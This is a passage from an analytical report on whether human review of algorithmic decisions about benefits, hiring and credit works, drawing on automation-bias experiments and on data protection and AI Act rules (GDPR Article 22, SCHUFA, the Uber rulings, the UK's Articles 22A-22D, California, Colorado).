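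The second figure is less certain than the first because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. The experiments also covered very different tasks and measured outcomes from speed to creative quality. They did not include simple predictive models, so the figures don't apply directly to a scorecard like the Dutch one.

However, older systems showed the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them before generative AI was in wide use. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an officer does under design B. People working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone, with an effect size of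 0.23. For tasks of choosing between fixed options, this shortfall was 0.27.

People and the AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One of the studies in the analysis gave people from the same pool different tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
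|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI has made a mistake, which would explain both rows. If they are right, an agency that buys a model because it is more accurate than its officers will have a problem if it relies on the same officers to correct it, because their help would be least reliable where the model was strongest.

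A wrongful suspension is worse than a missed fraud, so review by officers could slightly lower overall accuracy and still protect claimants. But the agency would need evidence that officers catch wrongful suspensions.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

Researchers have seldom tested whether human review makes decisions fairer. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that there are still few studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions. One large experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's own research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, describe how it worked:

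1. The researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each did as many sums as possible in five minutes. Each also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to give back to the lender.
2. The researchers used these results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would perform. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.
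3. In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants, 12 times in a row. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from the fair version and a third had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the professionals that relying on these models might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. Many real reviewers get less information than this.

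Neither the fair nor the generic version of the AI prevented discrimination. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair version, they no longer favoured women, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic version, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the biased advice.

The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), reports algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI.

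Biased advice can do harm even if people mostly ignore it. If it raises a man's chance of being chosen over an equally good woman from 50 to 55 per cent, employers will choose 550 men and 450 women in 1,000 such pairings. No single recruiter would appear to be simply following the machine's advice, and an override rate of 45 per cent would look like active oversight.

The evidence of selective reliance is more mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more often when it agreed with them. But these preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI, so the AI seems not to have changed how much the professionals' existing prejudices influenced them.

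The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants, who generally put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Their position resembles that of the penalised officer, except that nobody had threatened them. The experiment involved only a few euros and applicants whom the professionals never met, so recruiters filling a real vacancy might take more care or might be more rushed.

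### Teachers, stereotypes and civil servants

In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that researchers should take algorithm-related biases in government seriously. They had already tested for two such biases in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert.

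The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective reliance. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, though nobody knows how long such an effect would last.

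These experiments counted automation bias only when participants trusted a machine more than a human expert. That distinction may not matter to a claimant, who still loses her money if an officer accepts a wrong prediction from a model just as readily as from a colleague. A model can also make many more predictions than a colleague can.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Experts can be misled too, though less easily than beginners. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

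The second and third columns below give the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The last column is calculated from those shares, assuming they apply to the final 40 images.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong | Implied correct ratings out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
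| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |

A person who accepted every suggestion would have got 28 right. The very experienced radiologists corrected between five and six of the 12 wrong suggestions but also rejected about five correct ones, so their review gained almost nothing. The other groups would have done better by accepting everything. In the formula for errors left after review, c (the share of wrong suggestions corrected) was below one half even for the best readers, and v (the share of correct suggestions rejected) was close to one fifth for every group.

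Matching the exact category on the scale is a stricter test than noticing a cancer, so some of these mistakes may have been minor. The opening run of correct suggestions probably also made the radiologists more trusting. The figures don't show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misread without any suggestion, because they only compare correct suggestions with wrong ones. Even so, the gap between about 80 per cent and 20 per cent is too large for an agency to assume that qualified staff will notice when its model is wrong.

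### A hotline with faulty scores

The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a real workplace. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines an American hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to show some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

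The staff had heard what the caller said, so a low score beside an account of serious abuse would look odd to them. The uninformed officer, who sees only a score of 87 out of 100, has nothing to compare it with. Staff can also notice a score that contradicts the facts more easily than a bias they share with the model. If hotline workers and the model both treated poverty as a sign of neglect, the workers would not notice the mistake.

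The study is still important because it tested experienced staff in their normal jobs, whereas laboratory participants often judge strangers from a few lines of data and have little reason to care about the result.

### Override rates and Durham's HART tool

In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which classified suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers used the result when deciding whether to charge a suspect or offer them a place on a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. Officers made the final decision, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they frequently followed the tool, and calls this a classic case of automation bias.

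That description may be correct, but frequent agreement doesn't prove it, because officers who checked every file carefully would also often agree with a good tool. Testing the description would require comparing how often officers followed HART when it was right and when it was wrong, as the hotline study did. The EDPS gives neither those figures nor an override rate.

A low override rate is easier to interpret alongside other facts about the system. In the Polish system for sorting job seekers, advisers changed the computer's choice in fewer than one in a hundred cases. This probably had more to do with pressure from managers not to override the computer than with the accuracy of its categories, though the computer might have been right almost every time.

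### British employers and the rejected candidates

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers on how they use recruitment software. The ICO concluded in *Recruitment rewired* (2026) that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions, although some thought they were only using decision support.

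The software scored CVs, written answers, games and video interviews, mostly before a candidate had met anyone. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that the conflict between saving time and involving a person was clearest when employers rejected people. One company in the report receives around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee and graduate jobs. At five minutes per application, a recruiter would need more than 800 hours to read them all, which is most of the time the company hoped to save.

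Some employers reject candidates without any human review. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* cites a survey of 1,000 British human resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a company that runs background checks. In it, 37 per cent said that they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's example of genuine review is a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score, answers and CV before making a decision.

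The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not investigate what happened to candidates. Employers with poor practices could have declined to take part, so the true situation may be worse. The evidence does not show how often the software was wrong or how many good candidates it rejected. It does show that recruiters are not always asked to review a rejection, and in those cases their automation bias cannot be why it stands.

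### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, the researcher on government algorithms, draws a broader conclusion from evidence of this kind. His 2022 paper argues roughly as follows:

1. Many policies allow governments to use algorithms in sensitive decisions as long as a person oversees them.
2. These policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.
3. The evidence suggests that people usually can't.
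4. The policies therefore give the public false reassurance, while agencies gain a way to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm.

Wilson and colleagues quote Green, who calls the second step "an uninterrogated assumption" and the result "a loophole". Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to obtain public approval.

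Critics can challenge the third step with the hotline study, in which staff did recognise faulty scores. The experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found less deference to algorithms than many people expect. So a blanket claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong. But most of the other results support the weaker claim that human review is unreliable unless someone has shown otherwise, which is enough for the argument.

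Another reply is that reviewers do more than correct errors. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer who phones an applicant about an odd entry in her accounts may provide something that accuracy tests don't measure. Green could accept this and still question whether loan officers have time for such calls.

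The fourth step is harder to test because nobody can observe what agencies would have done without oversight rules. They might have abandoned their flawed algorithms or used them with no reviewers. However, the ICO's findings support part of this step. Many employers wrongly believed that a person was making the decisions, so they had not set up the safeguards that the law requires for automated ones, and this left candidates with less protection.

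None of this justifies removing reviewers. An agency that dismissed its officers but kept the same model would lose whatever corrections they make and still have the model's flaws. Green's argument is most convincing as a rule about the burden of proof, under which an agency gets no credit for human oversight until it can show that its officers catch mistakes.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

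A reviewer who has already formed her own view can compare it with the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in 2021 with 199 people who had AI advice on replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to make a choice before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. People accepted wrong advice less often under these designs than when they were simply shown the AI's answer and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so reviewers who have to use them will probably complain.

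Design C uses the same principle, but it takes more time than design B because the officer has to work through the whole claim. An agency could limit the extra time by asking for an independent decision on only some of the files, provided that officers didn't know in advance which ones.

Smaller obstacles can also change behaviour. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested extra steps, such as pressing an additional button, before people could see a language model's answer. People then consulted the model less often, with little effect on their accuracy. They also consulted it less on topics without the extra step, so a measure aimed at the agency's difficult claims could affect how officers treat its easy ones.

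### Explanations, warnings and responsibility

In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. But in the generative AI experiments they analysed in 2026, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations.

The newer result is encouraging, but it concerns improvement over people working alone. People could improve just by accepting more advice from an AI that is usually right, and they would then accept more of its mistakes too. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that the comparison is exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without them. In the JRC experiment, the professionals' choices became biased even though explanations showed exactly how gender affected each grade.

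Warnings seem to work better when they are specific. In an experiment on personnel selection, people who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but people who learned only that they were responsible for the decision did not. Having to justify a decision to someone may still help, since *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. It also cites evidence that time pressure and complicated tasks increase reliance on the machine, so a warning on the screen probably can't make up for giving officers 30 seconds per file.

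### Giving people a different job

Under design B, the model and the officer answer the same question, and the officer's answer prevails. The agency could divide the work instead. The model might check whether the dates and amounts in a file agree, while the officer decides whether a suspension would cause hardship.

In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results than those without, whether the comparison was with people alone or with the better of person and machine. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but so uncertain that the true effect could have been negative. Dividing the labour is promising, but there is little direct evidence for it, especially in decisions about people's rights.

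The JRC team recommends looking beyond the individual reviewer, for example by asking reviewers to justify their overrides, giving them data on their performance and biases, and monitoring final decisions for discrimination. In the team's own experiment, monitoring final decisions would have revealed the nationality bias that the professionals added, which testing the fair model alone would have missed.

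### How many planted errors are enough?

The researchers in the mammography study knew which suggestions were wrong because they had planted the errors. Planting errors doesn't necessarily help reviewers catch more of them, but a manager could use the results to see which officers need more time or training.

A useful test needs more than a handful of files. If an officer catches a share p of n planted errors, the approximate 95 per cent margin of error is:

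$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An officer who catches six of 12 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 50 per cent, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way. With 100 planted errors, the margin falls to about 10 points. The agency could reach 100 by combining several officers' results, but it would then learn the team's rate and not any individual officer's.

To look for selective reliance, the agency would have to plant matching errors in the files of different groups and compare how many officers catch in each. With 100 errors in citizens' files and 100 in foreigners' files, it would easily detect an officer who caught 60 per cent of the errors for citizens and 20 per cent of those for foreigners. With that sample, a gap of five points could be due to chance, and the agency would need well over 1,000 files per group to be reasonably sure of detecting it.

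## When data protection law treats a decision as solely automated

Under data protection law, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The person affected then gains extra rights, such as having a human reconsider the decision. Otherwise, only the ordinary rules on personal data apply. The test is yes-or-no, but human review varies widely. An officer may glance at a case or investigate it fully, and may catch 5 per cent of a model's mistakes or 60 per cent.

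### Article 22 and its origins

The rule is much older than deep learning. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated, for example, their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Article 22 of the GDPR, which replaced it in 2018, kept the core of the rule, added explicit consent as an exception, and gave people rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

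Article 22 applies only if three conditions are all met, according to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that is better known as the SCHUFA judgment:

- There is a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court reads it broadly enough to include a calculated score.
- The decision is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health or behaviour.
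- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Suspending a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another example of a decision that Article 22 covers.

Article 22 describes a "right", but the court treats it as a prohibition in principle. It applies without anyone having to invoke it, so it protects even claimants who have never heard of it.

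An organisation may take a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency would normally need such a law, because its claimants have no contract with it and can hardly refuse consent if they need the money. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as possible purposes of such a law.

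The law must also include safeguards, which according to the CJEU must at least allow people to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on special categories of data, such as health, religion and ethnic origin. Article 22 can therefore permit design A if a legislature has authorised it, but the claimant may not reach a human until after her payment has stopped.

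### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

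If the court had accepted this argument, OQ might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The court saw a risk that companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work this way. It held that calculating a score is itself a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

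A commentary from Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court of Justice relied on this description from the German court when it ruled that the score was a decision. The Court set no percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score, and a percentage alone would not have been a good test. If a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its staff might be copying the score, or reading each file and independently reaching the same conclusion. A regulator could find out by giving staff the same files with different scores. If refusals fell from 95 to 10 when only the score changed, the bank would clearly be drawing strongly on it.

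It is less clear whether the judgment applies to design B, where the model and the officer belong to the same agency. In its argument about the missing explanation, the court assumed separate organisations, and this agency can't claim to lack access to its own model. But under design B the score can determine a claimant's income as firmly as a credit score determines whether someone gets a loan. That seems a good reason to apply the same principle, though a court could instead ask whether the officer's review was meaningful.

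When Article 22 applies, the organisation must also give the person meaningful information about the logic involved. The court explained this duty further in its 2025 ruling on CK's phone contract.

### Uber, Ola and the symbolic reviewer

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human role in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts after the company's systems detected signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team of employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted in 2021 that the decisions were therefore not solely automated.

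The appeal court disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, and concluded that the drivers had lost their work through solely automated decisions. In a separate ruling that day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions.

The Uber ruling is particularly useful to people who can't see what happens inside an organisation. A driver can't know how long an employee looked at his file or whether the employee had ever rejected the system's conclusion. The company does know, and it lost because it couldn't produce convincing evidence. An agency that used design B and recorded only that an officer had clicked "approve" would have the same difficulty.

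Both rulings come from a national court, so courts elsewhere in the EU don't have to follow them.

### The United Kingdom's new rules

After Brexit, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. They don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

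Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling.

The largest change is that a British organisation no longer needs a contract, a specific law or consent before it takes most solely automated decisions. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Under Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

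Design A is therefore easier to introduce in Britain than in the EU, although Britain still restricts its use with special categories of data. If the agency's model used health records to assess disability benefits, the agency would generally need either the claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval, which cases count as having meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to exclude 30-second reviews or to accept a weak form of review as sufficient.

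The *Data Protection Act 2018* sets different tests for the police and the intelligence services. The police rules cover only decisions with adverse effects. A police force can also skip the usual safeguards where necessary, for instance to avoid harming an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an officer has that opportunity, the decision falls outside the rule even if the officer never uses it.

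### What the regulator counts as meaningful

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026, but it is not yet final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and its *Technology* page dates the final version "Winter 2026". On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The final version will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

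In the draft itself, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

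The criteria apply to every decision about a person, so checking a sample is not enough, and the review has to come before the decision takes effect. If an officer checked some of design A's suspensions each month, all of them would still be solely automated. Designing the model or entering its data doesn't count as involvement in the decision either.

The three officers described earlier would each struggle to meet a different criterion. The hurried officer can't take the relevant data into account, and the uninformed officer doesn't know the system's logic or the factors behind a score. The penalised officer may meet both criteria and still lack real discretion.

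The same process can make solely automated decisions about some people but not others. In a case study from the ICO, a recruitment tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review everyone, but examines the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The red candidates have received solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button to reject each of them. Binns and Veale call this selective automation, and the ICO's approach handles it well because it looks at what happened to each candidate.

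The draft is weaker on simple rules. According to the ICO, a system that only applies a rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, is not making a decision of its own. The script that stops payment to anyone whose form arrives late might therefore fall outside the special rules, although its effect on a claimant could be severe. An agency could make the same argument about a system like Robodebt, since people chose the averaging formula and the software applied it. The ICO could answer that estimating someone's earnings evaluates personal information, unlike checking a payment card. An example of this kind would make the final guidance clearer.

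### The EU's proposed amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that includes an amendment to Article 22. The amendment would replace the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may take them. The list would contain the three situations already allowed, but an organisation could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

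The amendment would matter to a bank that could have its staff assess every loan. Under the current wording, a customer can argue that automating the assessment is convenient for the bank but not necessary. The amendment would remove that argument. It would change little for the benefits agency, which relies on a law, and it would not settle how much human review a decision needs before it no longer counts as solely automated.

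The EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Four days later, the European Parliament had still not adopted its own (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies until both institutions agree on a final text.

### California and Colorado

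California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare, when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. To keep its technology from being classed this way, a business needs a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

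This is close to the ICO's draft criteria. An earlier Californian draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator removed that part after businesses objected to its breadth. The Californian rules apply to businesses and not to public authorities, so they would cover a large letting company that screens tenants but not the benefits agency.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, used a test of influence instead. It covered AI systems that made consequential decisions, including those about essential government services, or were a "substantial factor" in making them. A substantial factor was an AI output that assisted the decision and could alter its outcome. Even careful human review did not exempt a system that met this definition.

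The 2024 text excluded systems that look for deviations from earlier decision-making patterns, as long as they were not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. Legislators postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 to allow time to revise it, so the 2024 wording is more useful as an example of a different test than as a guide to current duties.

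### The tests applied to the three designs

The table applies each test to the benefits agency, except in the Californian row, which assumes a business making a comparable decision. "Token review" means that the officer approves every suspension without reading it.

| Test | Design A | Design B with real review | Design B with token review | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated, so needs a law | Probably outside, unless the score counts as the decision | Solely automated | Outside |
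| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated, so needs safeguards | Outside | Solely automated | Outside |
| UK intelligence services | Entirely automated | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| California | Covered | Outside | Covered | Outside |
| Colorado's 2024 text | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably excluded |

If design A gave officers 48 hours to veto a suspension, it would satisfy the intelligence services' test, because the officers would have an opportunity to intervene. Under the UK's general rules, the veto period would change the result only for claims that an officer properly examined before the deadline.

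The results for design C assume that the flag has no effect until a second person has reviewed the claim. If the agency withholds payment while it waits for that review, as the Dutch benefits office sometimes did with new applicants, the delay might itself be a solely automated decision. The agency could avoid this by continuing to pay until the review is finished.

### Does the test reward a token reviewer?

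Critics argue that a yes-or-no test gives organisations the wrong incentive. Adding a reviewer lets them avoid the cost of safeguards, so they have a reason to choose the cheapest review that will pass. Suppose the agency's model proposes 8,400 suspensions. Officers would need 400 seven-hour working days to review them at 20 minutes per file, but only ten at 30 seconds per file.

In law, a token reviewer is not supposed to stop a decision from counting as solely automated. The Uber ruling and the ICO's draft both reject symbolic review, and the British statute makes this explicit with the word "meaningful". A completely passive reviewer satisfies only one test in the table, the one for the intelligence services.

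Enforcement is harder because someone has to discover that the review was a formality, and an organisation that misclassifies its own system will probably not tell people about rights it thinks they don't have. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's effects, reports that only 1 per cent of British businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment suggests that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But if other businesses misclassify their software as often as the employers in the ICO's recruitment study did, the survey missed a good deal of automation.

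The ICO tells organisations to record how a human was involved. Records of how long each file was open, which documents the officer read and how she dealt with planted errors would be much better evidence of this than a box marked "reviewed", which would prove very little. Most of these records would be easy to collect.

Even if every organisation were honest, the tests would still depend on how a person reviews decisions, not on how many mistakes the person catches. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. An agency with well-qualified officers could therefore pass the legal test and still leave most of its model's mistakes uncorrected.

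The claimants might then have fewer rights than under full automation. Suppose the model would wrongly suspend 1,000 people. Under design B, the officers meet the ICO's criteria but catch only 20 per cent of the mistakes. That leaves 800 people without their money, and Article 22C gives none of them a right to contest the decision. Under design A, all 1,000 people lose a payment, but the agency must let them contest it. If 300 do so and 270 succeed, 730 wrongful suspensions remain. Design A leaves fewer lasting mistakes in this example, although it interrupts more people's income.

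Benefits claimants usually have a separate right of appeal, which would narrow the difference. Job applicants seldom have one.

Under a test based on a system's influence on a decision, like Colorado's in 2024, organisations can't avoid their duties by adding a token reviewer. But they also have no legal incentive to add a good one, and the test covers many more systems, including some that contribute only a little to a decision. Legislators could give everyone basic rights to information and a challenge whenever a machine materially influences a serious decision, and keep stricter duties for decisions without meaningful review. Organisations would then still have a reason to employ real reviewers, and people would lose fewer protections if a decision about them was wrongly classed as meaningfully reviewed.

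British public law may already fill part of the gap. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that officials who rely on AI recommendations have a duty to inquire into the system itself. The duty comes from *Tameside*, a 1976 case in which an education minister ordered a council to carry out a plan to replace its grammar schools. The minister doubted that the council could select pupils in time if teachers refused to help, but had not found out whether it could. The order was unlawful because he lacked the information needed to judge whether the council was acting unreasonably.

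On Samiul Huq's account, an officer who relies heavily on a fraud score would need to know the facts of the claim and have good grounds for thinking the model suitable and reliable. The more she relied on the model, the more inquiry she would have to make, so she would still have to inquire even if her involvement was meaningful.

Courts enforce the duty only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, and the legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether that standard is strict enough for AI that threatens fundamental rights. Samiul Huq thinks the standard can adapt, because the more officials rely on a system, the more important information about its reliability becomes to a rational decision. Even if the courts agree with Huq, the duty binds public authorities, not private employers. If a company rejected a job candidate after a glance at a red score, the candidate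 would still have to show that the glance was not meaningful review before Article 22C could help.

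## Whether human involvement changes a system's risk class under the EU AI Act

Meaningful human review can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it seldom changes a system's risk class under the AI Act, which classifies systems mainly by their purpose. The European Commission takes human involvement into account when it considers adding a use to the Act's list of high-risk uses. Human involvement does not affect whether a company's system is on that list, but it can affect whether the system qualifies for an exemption.

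The provider makes these checks. It develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A benefits agency that built its own fraud model would be both.

### A list of purposes

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, asylum and public benefits. (A separate rule covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.) The entry on benefits covers systems that help public authorities evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Housing and minimum-income benefits count, so the agency's fraud model falls under this entry.

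The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out a short argument for ignoring human involvement at this stage:

1. A system is on the list if its intended purpose includes a listed use.
2. Adding a person does not change the system's purpose or the area in which it operates.
3. Human involvement therefore "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

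The second premise can be challenged because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", and a provider could make an officer's approval one of those conditions. The list is better support for the Commission's position. Its asylum entry covers systems that assist officials in examining applications, and its entry on courts covers systems that assist judges. Those entries would cover very little if having a human decision-maker were enough to take a system off the list.

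There is also a practical reason. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider that could avoid the high-risk class by promising oversight would no longer be legally required to provide it.

The Home Office defended its visa streaming tool by arguing that it only allocated applications. That defence would probably fail in an EU country, because the draft classes a system that ranks visa applicants by predicted overstay risk as high-risk. Software that only works out which office or official should assess a benefit claim is not on the high-risk list.

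The Act covers only AI systems, which must infer how to produce their outputs, so some fully automated systems fall outside it. Robodebt's division of annual income by 26 probably would not count as inference.

Human involvement matters more at the boundary between high-risk and prohibited systems. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. An officer's approval of the prediction would not be enough to meet this exception, because the human assessment needs its own factual basis.

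### How the Commission can extend the list

Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses within the eight areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Under Article 7(2), it must consider "the extent to which the AI system acts autonomously" and "the possibility for a human to override a decision or recommendations" that may lead to harm. It must also consider any imbalance of power between the deployer and the people affected, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome.

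Under the reversibility criterion, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". The Commission therefore could not treat a wrongful suspension as easily reversible just because the agency later refunded the money.

The override criterion is looser because it mentions only the possibility of an override. Suppose the Commission considered adding systems that decide on tax relief, which the draft places outside the benefits entry. Even officials like the penalised officer would count as able to override these systems. The wording allows the Commission to ask how many mistakes such officials catch, but doesn't require it to.

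None of the criteria in Article 7(2) mentions opacity, but the European Commission gives it as one reason why systems for examining asylum applications are on the list.

Article 7(2) is compatible with the draft's position on human involvement. The Commission considers how much control people have over a type of system when it decides whether to list the use as high-risk. A provider can't reopen that question for its own product, even if people have unusually good control over it.

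### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned documents into text or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity, for example by correcting the grammar of a decision without changing the outcome.
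- It detects patterns in decisions, or deviations from earlier patterns, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions and internal guidelines that a caseworker needs.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly and treats them as the only way to qualify for the exemption. If the agency planted 1,000 errors and its officers caught 950, Design B would still be high-risk, because good oversight is not one of the conditions. But a system that meets a condition can be exempt even if some risk remains.

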